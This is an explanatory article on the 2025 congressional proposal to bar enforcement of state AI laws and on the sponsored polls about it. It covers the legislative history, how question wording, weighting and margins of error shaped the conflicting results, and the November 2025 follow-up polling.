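# Polling on the 2025 proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws

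## What was the moratorium, and what does a reader need to know about the polls?

In 2025, Republicans in the US Congress tried to bar states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. They put this proposal, the AI moratorium, into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that contained most of President Trump's tax and spending programme. The House of Representatives passed the bill with the moratorium in May. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and the bill became law without it a few days later.

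Three organisations paid for polls on the moratorium while Congress was still debating it. Two of them opposed the moratorium and found majorities of voters against it. The third, a technology trade group, found that three quarters of voters preferred a single national AI policy. Whether these results conflict depends on the exact wording of the questions and how well it matched a proposal that changed several times between May and July.

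### What the provision would have done

The moratorium was subsection (c) of section 43201 in the House-passed *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. The rest of the section would have given the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) would have barred every state, city and county from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce.

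The last category, automated decision systems, includes a good deal of ordinary software. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, gives the definition in full. It covers any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that issues a score, classification or recommendation and so materially influences a human decision.

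The moratorium would have let states enforce provisions that carried a criminal penalty and laws that met three conditions. The law's main purpose had to be removing obstacles to AI or speeding up its adoption, it could put no substantive requirement on AI beyond what federal law or an even-handed general law already demanded, and any fee it charged had to reflect costs. Even a mild law written to restrain AI would have failed the first condition.

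Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, noted in her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states could still have passed AI laws, but she thought they were unlikely to if they could not enforce them. Her list of laws at risk includes Colorado's requirement that developers take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, California's rule that they disclose information about their training data, and laws that let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue. Cantwell was fighting the provision, so her list reflects an advocate's reading, but she marks some laws as only possibly affected. These include Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from imitations of their voices and later became important. The Markup cited a count by Stanford researchers of 131 AI regulations that 43 states had enacted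 since 2016.

Preemption is federal law overriding state law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause allows it, and Congress often uses it to replace many state standards with one national standard. Congress can also override state law without replacing it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposed the provision, defines preemption more narrowly in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. It says preemption replaces state statutes with federal ones, while a moratorium only pauses them. Section 43201 contained no federal rules for AI companies to follow while the state rules were suspended.

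Supporters did not really dispute that the moratorium set no national standard. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told colleagues that the country needed one. Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) quotes him as adding, "I'm not saying we have, but we're hopefully going to find a solution." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objected to the moratorium for this reason. In an op-ed that the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats excerpted in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, he warned of "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". A voter who wants one national AI policy therefore wants something the moratorium did not provide.

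### From the House to the 99 to 1 vote

Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, which is why a party with 53 seats would want to use it. But the Byrd rule excludes provisions that do not affect the budget, or whose effect on it is, as the Center for American Progress put it in a June commentary, merely incidental to their policy purpose. A plain ban on enforcing state laws was clearly at risk of being excluded, and most of the redrafting in June was an attempt to avoid that.

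Guthrie released the first text on Sunday, May 11. His committee rejected a Democratic amendment to remove the moratorium, then approved the text on May 14 by 29 votes to 24, according to Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* describes how the drafters added the words "limiting, restricting" and "entered into interstate commerce" and the exemption for criminal penalties before the full House voted. The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

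Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican and one of the 215 who voted for the bill, said on June 3 that "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there." Two days later the Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz of Texas, published its own version. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) reported that the committee had replaced the outright ban with a requirement that states pause AI regulation to get a share of $500 million in federal money for AI infrastructure. The money would go through BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal programme to extend broadband. Axios (2025) reported that by June 23 the drafters had renamed the provision a "temporary pause". The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, allowed it to stay in the bill.

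Supporters and opponents disagreed to the end about how voluntary the new version was. The Center for American Progress argued that Cruz's first draft still worked as a blanket ban, and noted that the Senate text had dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws. Cantwell said that states could lose their existing broadband money. Cruz's office answered that only states that chose to take the new funds ran that risk. Broadband Breakfast, in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025), read the late-June language much as Cruz did. Even on that reading, a state that took the new money and then broke the pause could forfeit its earlier grant, so far more than $500 million was at stake.

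On June 29 Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium, agreed on a compromise. It cut the pause to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image or voice, as long as they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed out the same evening that the burden of a law like the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so the exemption would probably not have protected the laws Blackburn wanted to save.

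Blackburn abandoned the deal the next night and joined Cantwell on an amendment to strike the whole provision. Cruz withdrew the compromise, which left the ten-year version up for a vote. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log for *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no. Cruz himself voted to strike, so not all 99 senators who did so disliked the idea of a moratorium.

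### The case for and against

Supporters said that a patchwork of state laws would slow American AI companies, help China catch up, and hurt startups most because they cannot afford fifty sets of lawyers. They also said a pause would give Congress time to write national rules. The trade associations and conservative groups that Cruz's committee quoted in *ICYMI*, its press release on the provision, make these points repeatedly, and several use the word "patchwork".

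Opponents said that only the states were acting on AI's harms to children or on deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, quote a letter from Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide and who called the moratorium a licence to market dangerous products. Others, including many Republicans, objected on grounds of states' rights. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025) counts 17 Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general among the critics.

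### The three polls

The sponsors of the three polls each hired a professional polling firm. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, published the first poll in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, published the second in its *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025). The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and children, published the third in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*.

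| Interviews (2025) | Sponsor and pollster | Sample | Text before Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20–22 | Common Sense Media, Echelon Insights | 1,022 voters | House bill: outright ten-year ban |
| June 3–4 | TechNet, Morning Consult | 2,065 registered voters | House bill as passed: outright ten-year ban |
| June 18 | Institute for Family Studies, YouGov | 763 people who voted in 2024 | Senate committee text: ten-year pause as a condition of federal funds |

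The House may have changed the bill's wording while Echelon was still interviewing, but this hardly matters, since both drafts banned enforcement outright for ten years. The change in the bill matters more for the June 18 poll. YouGov asked about legislation that would "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years", which describes the House bill, but the Senate had by then been working for almost two weeks on a version that tied the pause to federal funding. The Institute for Family Studies acknowledged in its write-up that the current text gave states a "choice" at the cost of federal funding.

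None of the three polls tested that funding condition, and the first two closed before the Senate committee had published it. The polls also didn't test the five-year compromise, which appeared eleven days after the last interviews and lasted little more than a day. The Senate struck its own version of the moratorium, and these polls can't show whether voters would have disliked that version just as much or found an optional pause easier to accept.

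The poll questions included arguments from both sides. Morning Consult told respondents that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year and asked whether this "fragmented system" would make it harder to beat China. Echelon asked whether people agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Such wording probably influenced answers more than it would have on a familiar issue. Many respondents must have first heard of the moratorium from the pollster, since even a member of Congress voted for it without knowing it was in the bill.

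### How such polls work

Polls like these usually draw on online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys. The people who answer never match the electorate exactly, so pollsters weight the responses. If too few young people respond, for example, each young respondent counts as slightly more than one person. Morning Consult weighted its sample by gender, age, education, race, region and 2024 vote, among other things. The polls also differed in whom they sampled. The TechNet poll sampled registered voters, about 10% of whom said they had not voted in 2024, while YouGov sampled people who had.

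All three polls were sponsored. Common Sense Media had led a coalition of 77 organisations against the moratorium earlier in May, scholars at the Institute for Family Studies had criticised it in print, and TechNet wanted national rules in place of state ones. Sponsorship is no reason to think anyone made up the numbers, but a sponsor usually has a say in which questions the pollster asks and which answers reach the press release. The best check is the toplines, the document that gives each question's wording and overall results. TechNet's lists the questions in numbered order, so a reader can see what respondents had heard before the question in the headline.

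Pollsters usually report a margin of error as well. For a share p of n respondents it is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far the share in a random sample typically falls from the share in the whole population. About 95 in 100 random samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. The margin is largest when p is one half, so pollsters quote the margin for that value. For Echelon's 1,022 voters, √(0.25/1,022) is about 0.0156, and multiplying by 1.96 gives ±3.1 percentage points. The same calculation gives ±2.2 points for the TechNet poll and ±3.5 for the Institute for Family Studies poll. Margins are larger for subgroups, such as about ±4.4 points for the 489 independents in TechNet's sample.

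The formula slightly understates even the error due to chance, because weighting reduces precision. For a survey of 1,320 adults, the simple formula would give a margin of ±2.7 points, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports ±3.48 because its weights raised the variance by a factor of 1.67. If Echelon's weights had the same effect, its margin would rise from ±3.1 points to about ±4.

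The formula also assumes that the pollster drew respondents at random, which is not how people join an online panel. It doesn't account for question wording either. If a loaded phrase moves respondents five points towards one answer, surveying 50,000 people instead of 500 won't reduce that shift, and the published margin doesn't include it. The same is true of bias from the order of the questions or a missing "don't know" option.

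## What did the polls that asked about a ten-year ban find?

Both polls that asked about the ban found far more voters against it than for it. Common Sense Media's poll found 59% opposed and 25% in support. The Institute for Family Studies, which used a different pollster and question, found 55% opposed and 18% in support. Common Sense Media also publicised much higher figures from its poll, including 81% and 86%, but these do not reliably show how many people opposed the ban.

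### The Common Sense Media poll

Echelon Insights finished its 1,022 interviews on the day the House passed the budget bill. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025) only paraphrases the main question, as whether voters supported or opposed a budget bill provision that would preempt states from regulating AI for ten years. Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation*, a news story with more of the results, does not give the exact wording either, but it shows that voters could answer "somewhat" or "strongly" on each side, and that the 59% and the 25% each combine the two.

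The other 16% took neither side. Mentioning the budget bill probably led some people to answer based on their opinion of Trump, which would make Democrats more likely to oppose the provision and Republicans more likely to support it. Even so, 50% of Republicans opposed it and 31% supported it.

In the same poll, 52% of voters said the provision made them less likely to support the budget bill, and 15% said more likely. But many of the 52% probably already opposed the bill for partisan reasons. In Echelon Insights' *May 2025 Voter Omnibus* (2025), a separate poll from two weeks earlier, 52% of voters disapproved of Trump's performance as president. Voters who already disliked his bill could still answer "less likely", so the question doesn't measure how many people changed their minds about it.

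Echelon also asked who should regulate AI, and 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to do it, so this result is not evidence of opposition to national rules. 53% trusted state and local leaders more to "regulate AI appropriately", while 15% trusted lawmakers in Washington more. The moratorium would have disappointed voters who trusted the states more but also wanted Congress to act, because it would have restricted state laws without setting federal rules.

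It isn't fully clear which voters the poll represents. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigned against the ban, calls the respondents likely voters in one part of its compilation *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* and registered voters in another. Both may be right, because Echelon included only registered voters in its omnibus poll and then weighted the sample to resemble likely voters.

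### Why 81% agreement is not 81% opposition

By June, Common Sense Media was promoting a different number. Its press release for a petition against the ban, *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025), omits the 59% and cites "more than 4 in 5 voters" who agreed with a statement about keeping states involved.

That statement first acknowledged that advances in AI are exciting but bring risks, then mentioned the sidelines and the "full decade". Among voters, 81% agreed and 11% disagreed. The statement gave only one side of the argument. Plenty of people might also have agreed with a case for the ban that mentioned China or fifty conflicting sets of rules. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, particularly on a subject they have barely thought about, a tendency called acquiescence.

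Echelon's own numbers show how loose the link is between agreeing with the statement and opposing the ban. Since 81% agreed and only 59% opposed, at least 22% of voters agreed with the statement without opposing the ban. Among Republicans the gap is at least 28 points, because 78% agreed and 50% opposed. Some voters agreed with the statement and supported the ban. The 81% who agreed and the 25% who supported the ban add up to 106%, so at least 6% of voters must be in both groups. That is about a quarter of the ban's supporters. (This assumes that Echelon put both questions to everyone, and rounding could move the result by a point.)

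Other statements in the poll have the same weakness. On one, 77% agreed that states should have the right to make laws about technology and that "Congress should not take that right away from them", while 13% disagreed. Respondents also agreed, by 81% to 12%, that Congress should leave alone state laws that protect children's safety and privacy online. And 70% agreed that Congress should not prohibit state AI regulation because doing so could roll back protections for children, a statement that includes an argument for agreeing with it.

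When pollsters test arguments from both sides, they often find majorities for both. A University of Maryland survey asked about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Between 74% and 81% of respondents found the arguments for the treaty convincing, and between 60% and 64% found the arguments against it convincing. After hearing both, 74% wanted the US to work towards the treaty. A poll that tested only the arguments against could have reported that most people found them convincing, without showing that most people supported the treaty.

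Voters can also agree with arguments on both sides of the AI debate. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) showed voters quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. More voters agreed than disagreed with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works "against the working man". More also agreed than disagreed, by 35% to 21%, with the White House adviser David Sacks that the country should clear away red tape to help its AI companies win.

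Given two options, 86% of voters preferred an approach that focuses on protecting children and teenagers from dangers online, and only 7% preferred one that generally avoids regulation for the sake of growth and innovation. But few people will choose against protecting children, and neither option mentions which level of government should do it. Someone who wants Congress to pass one strict child safety law and override the states would also choose the first option. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 11% of voters chose child protection and also supported the ban, which is more than four in ten of the ban's supporters.

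The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* reports a similar question from September 2025. By 9 to 1, voters wanted Congress to put making chatbots safer for children ahead of advancing the AI industry through measures "such as preemption". Because voters were choosing between two priorities, the margin doesn't measure opposition to preemption itself.

The 59% is the best measure of opposition in Echelon's poll, because the question asked about the provision and let people take either side. The order of the questions could still have affected it. Echelon also asked about frightening subjects, and 93% of voters were concerned about children seeing highly sexualised AI content, 92% about deepfakes and 85% about the effect of AI chatbots and companions on young people. If those questions came first, voters would have had them in mind when asked about the ban. Common Sense Media's release does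 not give the order.

### The Institute for Family Studies poll

YouGov's question for the institute was "Do you support or oppose Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A ..." Among voters, 36% strongly opposed the legislation, 19% somewhat opposed it, 11% somewhat supported it and 7% strongly supported it. The 27% who were not sure outnumbered supporters.

About a third of voters strongly opposed the ban. If strong opposition is the closest poll measure of hatred, that is a smaller share than James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, implied when he said "the American people hate it".

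The Institute for Family Studies reported that Trump voters opposed the legislation by 44% to 23%, with 33% not sure. Harris voters opposed it by 65% to 14%, with 20% not sure. Opposition was 70% among voters aged 18 to 34 and 45% among those aged 65 and over. It also rose with family income, from 49% among voters below $50,000 to 56% between $50,000 and $120,000 and 67% above $120,000.

The institute called the opposition "strikingly uniform", but it ranged from 44% to 70%. Support for the ban varied less, from 18% to 20% across the three income groups. Opposition was 18 points higher among high-income voters than among low-income voters. Subtracting the published shares from 100% leaves nearly a third of low-income voters undecided, against about one in seven high-income voters. Richer voters were therefore more likely to have an opinion, and most of the extra opinions were against the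 ban.

Even with undecided respondents excluded, Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to oppose the ban (about 82% compared with about 66%).

### How much could chance change these leads?

The margin of error for a single share is the wrong one for a lead, which is the gap between two shares. To get the right one, score each respondent +1 for opposing the ban, −1 for supporting it and 0 for not being sure. If p1 is the share opposed and p2 the share in support, the average score is the lead, p1 − p2. The average squared score is p1 + p2, because opponents and supporters each contribute 1 and everyone else contributes 0. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives a margin of

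1.96 × √((p1 + p2 − (p1 − p2)²)/n)

For the institute's whole sample, p1 is 0.55, p2 is 0.18 and n is 763. The numerator is 0.73 − 0.37², or about 0.593, which gives a margin of about 5.5 points. The lead is therefore 37 ± 5.5 points, compared with a margin of ±3.5 points for a single share.

We have to assume a sample size for Trump voters. Trump won just under half of the national vote, so 370 of the 763 respondents is a reasonable guess. With shares of 44% and 23%, the lead among Trump voters is 21 ± 8 percentage points.

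Weighting widens both ranges. In YouGov's *Policy Support* (2025), another of the firm's surveys that spring, the weights had a standard deviation of 0.937. A standard approximation multiplies the variance by one plus the square of that number, or about 1.88, so every margin grows by a factor of 1.37. This turns ±2.9 points for that survey's 1,126 respondents into the ±4 that YouGov published. The institute's weights may have varied less, since its sample contained only people who had voted, so the factor gives a cautious estimate. For Echelon's poll, the table uses the 3.4-point margin that Mahoning Matters reported, which is about 1.11 times the simple formula's result.

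| Group | Respondents | Oppose | Support | Lead | Simple margin | With weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters, Echelon | 1,022 | 59% | 25% | 34 | ±5.2 | ±5.8 |
| Republicans, Echelon | about 360 | 50% | 31% | 19 | ±9.1 | ±10.1 |
| All voters, YouGov | 763 | 55% | 18% | 37 | ±5.5 | ±7.5 |
| Trump voters, YouGov | about 370 | 44% | 23% | 21 | ±8.1 | ±11.0 |
| Harris voters, YouGov | about 360 | 65% | 14% | 51 | ±7.5 | ±10.3 |

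The subgroup sizes are estimates. The one for Republicans follows Echelon's omnibus poll, in which 354 of 1,000 respondents called themselves Republicans.

All five leads are well outside the margin of error, so it is safe to conclude that more Republicans and more Trump voters opposed the ban than supported it. But neither poll establishes that most of them opposed it. Even the institute's claim of an overall majority is only narrowly supported, because its 55% has a margin of error of about 4.8 points after weighting. The parties did differ, since opposition's lead was 30 points larger among Harris voters than among Trump voters, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

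Results for age groups are less precise because fewer people are in each group. If the institute's sample had the same age profile as Echelon's omnibus, it contained roughly 160 voters under 35 and 220 aged 65 or over. The 25-point difference in opposition between them then has a margin of error of about 13 points, so younger voters really were more opposed. The institute's claim that younger voters opposed the ban by more than 7 to 1 is much less certain. It implies that at most 16 of the 160 supported the ban, and eight more supporters would have brought the ratio below 5 to 1.

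The 18-point difference between the top and bottom income groups is probably real. The smaller differences between the middle group and the groups on either side of it could easily be due to chance.

### What could the sponsors have changed?

Common Sense Media opposed the ban before it had any poll results. In its *Statement on House Reconciliation Bill Banning State AI Regulation for 10 Years* (2025), published the day after the first text came out, Steyer said the committee was considering legislation to "put industry interests over our kids' safety". On May 21, while Echelon was conducting its interviews, Common Sense Media (2025) released a coalition letter objecting that the ban "ties lawmakers' hands for a decade, sidelining policymakers". Echelon's questions to voters that week also referred to sidelines and a full decade. The poll seems to have doubled as a test of campaign messages,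 which is normal for an advocacy group to pay for, but it means the agreement figures mostly measure how well voters received those messages.

Echelon is an established firm co-founded by Kristen Soltis Anderson, a well-known Republican pollster, so there is little reason to suspect it of favouring Democrats. But it had worked for the client before. Common Sense Media's *Parents and Kids Agree* (2025) presents an earlier survey that Echelon conducted for the group with Lake Research Partners.

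The Institute for Family Studies was open about its position too. Its write-up of the poll notes that its scholars had criticised the provision for "failing to protect children and families", and lists state laws that the ban would block, including a Utah law on mental health chatbots. But YouGov, a large commercial polling firm, asked voters about the ban in 17 words, with no argument for either side and an explicit "not sure" option. Supporters of the ban might have preferred "pause" to the question's "block", though "block" fits the House bill.

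The institute could still choose whose answers to report. Toscano and Stone say the June survey had 1,000 respondents, so the published results appear to leave out about 240 people who had not voted in 2024. Non-voters tend to follow politics less, and including them would probably have raised the "not sure" share. The institute and Common Sense Media could also have chosen not to publish their polls if the results had been the opposite.

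Even so, sponsorship probably did not produce the whole result. Echelon's poll, which included a lot of material about children and states' rights, found a lead of 34 points. YouGov's plain question found a lead of 37, and the difference is well within the margin of error. If the extra material had produced most of Echelon's lead, that lead should have been clearly larger than YouGov's. The sponsors may have had their greatest influence through the questions they left out. Neither published a question about a ban combined with national AI rules, which many of the moratorium's supporters said they eventually wanted.

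## Why did other wordings give different answers?

TechNet asked voters about national AI rules but not about the ban. In early June 2025 its pollster, Morning Consult, asked 2,065 registered voters which of two arrangements they preferred, "even if neither is exactly right". The first, "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence", was chosen by 71%, and 29% chose "50 individual states mandating their own development policies around artificial intelligence". Morning Consult repeated the question at the end of the survey, when 76% chose the national policy.

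TechNet's members also wanted one national standard. When TechNet (2025) released the poll, its chief executive, Linda Moore, complained of state bills with "incompatible rules and requirements" and said that Americans "favor a single national policy". The poll results support her claim about a single national policy, but they don't show that voters supported the moratorium, which didn't include one.

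### What TechNet's poll asked

TechNet's published toplines list 15 numbered questions. Morning Consult did not tell voters in any of them that Congress was considering a ban on enforcing state laws, that the ban would last ten years, or that no federal rules would replace those laws.

Voters first answered general questions about the country, Trump and their own use of AI. Then 70% said they found it concerning that adversaries "like China" could be winning the AI race. Next, 63% agreed that a single national standard was important "so that America can set standards for the rest of the world". The 71% figure came after this, when voters chose between national and state policies for the first time. They had already heard one reason for a national standard and none for state laws, but most of the arguments came later.

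Morning Consult then told voters about the 1,000 state bills and showed them five statements, three of them about startups or small companies. Between 62% and 70% agreed with each one. Morning Consult presented the case for the states once, in a line about federal regulation being too slow and the need for states to "lead the way". In the same question, it then asked voters how concerned they were that startups would struggle under conflicting state laws.

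TechNet's arguments changed few answers. The number of people choosing the national policy rose from 1,473 to 1,561, or 4.3 points before rounding. The rise is too large to be chance, because the same people answered both times. The margin of error on the net change is about 1.96 × √s, where s is the number of people who switched in either direction. Even if half the sample had switched, which is very unlikely, the margin would be 63 people, less than the net change of 88. But the rise is small compared with the 42-point lead the policy already had, so TechNet can fairly say that its arguments did not create the majority.

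The missing "don't know" option inflated the result more. On the question just before the choice, 22% of voters had no opinion on whether a national standard was important. If the same share had answered "don't know" to the choice, drawn proportionally from both sides, the result would have been about 56% to 23%. Even if all of them had come from the national side, that side would still have led 49% to 29%.

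The preference for a national policy over 50 state policies looks solid, but voters could choose only one or the other. In Echelon's May poll, 73% had wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. Both of TechNet's options were also about AI "development". A rule on how a company trains its models concerns development, but a law against sexually explicit deepfakes mostly concerns what people do with AI once it is built. The moratorium would have covered much of both kinds of law. A voter could easily want one national policy for the companies that build AI and still expect their state to deal with deepfakes.

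TechNet even told voters that a national policy could leave room for the states. In the last of its five statements, it said that national standards would be vital for companies complying with the law in several states, and that they "can still allow states to address concerns" of their own residents. 70% agreed and 12% disagreed. The statement makes two claims, so it's hard to know which one people were agreeing with. Still, some of the 76% who chose the national policy a few questions later probably pictured states continuing to pass their own laws.

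TechNet's press release also went further than the questions, saying that a large majority believed AI development policy "should not be left to state and local governments". The closest agree-or-disagree statement was only that state and local authorities might lack the knowledge to find security vulnerabilities and should not set "national security standards" for AI.

### How one voter can give all these answers

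Imagine a voter who ranks four arrangements from best to worst:

1. national rules, with states free to add their own
2. national rules alone
3. state rules alone
4. no national rules and no state rules

TechNet offered this voter a choice between national rules alone and state rules alone, and the voter chose national rules. Echelon allowed "both" as an answer to who should regulate AI, so the voter chose that. The voter opposed the ban because it would have moved the country from state rules towards no rules. A voter with a single ranking of these options can give all three answers without being confused or misled.

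In one poll, 71% of voters chose a national policy, and in Echelon's poll, 59% opposed the ban. Those shares add up to 130%, so if both polls describe the same electorate, at least 30% of voters held both views.

Other voters may have chosen the national policy for different reasons, because TechNet did not say how strict it would be. In *AI Federalism*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Bullock (2025) gives two examples of federal law overriding state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut federal regulation of them too. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act restricts what states can require of medical devices, but as part of an elaborate system of federal rules. Someone who wants AI companies left alone and someone who wants a federal licensing agency could both have chosen TechNet's national policy.

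Bullock objects to the moratorium, not to deregulation by preemption in general. He says the moratorium would have overridden an extremely broad category of state law and "replaced it with nothing", whereas the airline law covered a narrow and well-understood category. None of the June polls asked voters about that difference.

### Four polls in late November 2025

Republicans revived preemption on November 20 by trying to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as must-pass. They had published no text when Bullock wrote, so pollsters had to describe a proposal whose details voters could not know.

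Four polls appeared within about a week. The Institute for Family Studies hired YouGov again, and TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) repeated most of the June questionnaire. *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a poll that Tavern Research ran for Demand Progress, a campaign group that had led a coalition of more than 250 organisations against the defence bill provision. YouGov also asked a question of its own, *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025).

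| Date (2025) | Sponsor and pollster | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published November 21 | Institute for Family Studies, YouGov | Voters | Support or oppose Congress blocking state AI regulation through a military spending bill | 57% oppose, 19% support, 24% not sure |
| November 22–24 | TechNet, Morning Consult | 1,978 registered voters | One national development policy or 50 state policies | 71% national, then 75% |
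| November 24–25 | Demand Progress, Tavern Research | 2,257 likely voters | States should or should not be allowed to make their own AI laws | 52% should, 35% should not, 12% not sure |
| November 26 | YouGov | 14,928 adults | Support or oppose the federal government blocking state AI laws | Just over a third on each side, 30% not sure |

TechNet's later poll showed each voter eight statements between the two choices, up from five in June. Support for the national policy rose 4.1 points between the choices, slightly less than in June, so the extra statements seem to have had no further effect.

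The parties also differed little, with 76% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats choosing the national policy the second time (TechNet, 2025). According to TechNet's headline, Americans preferred Congress, "Not Individual States or Other Entities", to lead on AI policy, but the question behind it did not offer the states as an answer. Voters could choose Congress (49%), the president (17%), "someone else" (14%) or no opinion (21%).

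The Institute for Family Studies dropped the moratorium's ten-year length from its question and added a mention of the military spending bill. Opponents led by 38 points, compared with 37 in June. The institute claimed "majorities across parties" in its highlights, which isn't quite right, because only 43% of Trump voters opposed the provision, while 25% supported it and 32% were not sure.

### Was it the wording or the people?

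The hardest difference to explain is between two YouGov polls from the same month. Voters opposed the moratorium by three to one in the poll the institute paid for, while a sample of all adults was almost evenly divided in YouGov's own poll. The different samples may explain part of the gap, since people who don't vote might care less about the issue or see it differently.

Differences between voters and all adults can't account for a gap this large. About six in ten American adults voted in 2024. If voters opposed blocking state laws by 57% to 19%, while all adults split about 35% to 35%, then non-voters would have to support blocking them by about 59% to 2%. No group in any of these polls came close to that margin.

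YouGov's later work also suggests that the wording mattered. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens its own question between March 31 and April 2, 2026, and 31% supported the federal government blocking state AI laws, 40% opposed it and 30% were not sure. Harris voters opposed it by 54% to 21%, while Trump voters supported it by 43% to 29%. Averaging the two groups gives an estimate for voters of about 32% in support and between 41% and 42% opposed, almost the same as for all adults, so restricting the sample to voters barely changes the result.

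Among Trump voters, opponents led by 18 points with the wording in the institute's November poll, while supporters led by 14 points with the other wording in April. Part of that difference could be a real change of opinion, because Trump signed an order against state AI laws between the two polls. But adults in YouGov's November poll, taken before he signed it, were already evenly divided.

Both of the institute's questions gave people an extra reason to say no. In June it was the moratorium's ten-year length, and in November it was the use of a military spending bill, which a voter might dislike whatever the provision said. Both questions also named Congress, while YouGov referred to "the federal government", which Trump voters may have associated with Trump. Some people may also have assumed that if the federal government blocked state laws, it would replace them with its own. These are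 guesses, because none of the pollsters tested the phrases against each other.

A pollster could easily test them by giving two versions of a question to different halves of the same sample. If the split is random, only the wording differs. TechNet did this in November with one of its statements. Half its voters read that "individual states" should not control how AI products develop nationwide, and the other half read the same about "large states like California or Texas". Disagreement was 17% with the first wording and 23% with the second. That 6-point difference, with a margin of error of about 3.5, was larger than the shift in opinion produced by eight arguments.

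### What happened when voters could choose both

In a Tavern Research poll for Demand Progress, voters chose between a single national standard that states could not add to and a minimum federal standard that they could, an option the June polls had left out. The minimum standard got 53% and the single standard 34%, with 13% not sure. In the same few days, 71% of voters in TechNet's poll chose a single national policy. Much of TechNet's majority therefore seems to have depended on the lack of a middle option, although a compromise that lets both levels of government act is bound to look attractive when nobody mentions its drawbacks.

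Only Republicans preferred the single national standard, by 46% to 38%. Democrats preferred the minimum standard by 61% to 24%, and independents did by 60% to 30%.

These figures need some caution because the question came sixteenth and only 1,529 people answered it, about a third fewer than the full sample. Those who answered may have been more interested in the subject. They had also just read three questions about a fight between the parties, including one that reported Democrats' view that the provision was "unpopular". Democratic respondents had read up to five more questions that attributed the bill to Trump and some Republicans. Many respondents were probably answering as party supporters by then.

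The next question came closest in any of these polls to testing a ban in exchange for federal rules. Tavern Research told respondents that some people thought blocking state regulation would make sense if a federal standard required transparency from major AI companies. Voters still said, by 56% to 31%, that states should be able to add their own rules. Republicans were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%.

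This counts against the idea that voters objected mainly to the lack of federal rules. Earlier in the same survey, before Tavern Research mentioned a possible federal standard for states to follow, 35% said that states should not be allowed to make their own AI laws. The figure was 34% when a national standard was offered and 31% with the transparency requirements. If the missing federal rules had been the main objection, support for restricting the states should have risen. Among Republicans it rose from 41% to 46%, then fell to 40%. Among Democrats it fell from 30% to 24% and then 22%, perhaps because they had by then read so much about Trump. Some voters surely do rank national rules alone above state rules alone, but many others want states to keep their powers whatever Congress does.

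### Preemption since then

After Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*. It also took steps to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. This revived the approach of Cruz's Senate draft.

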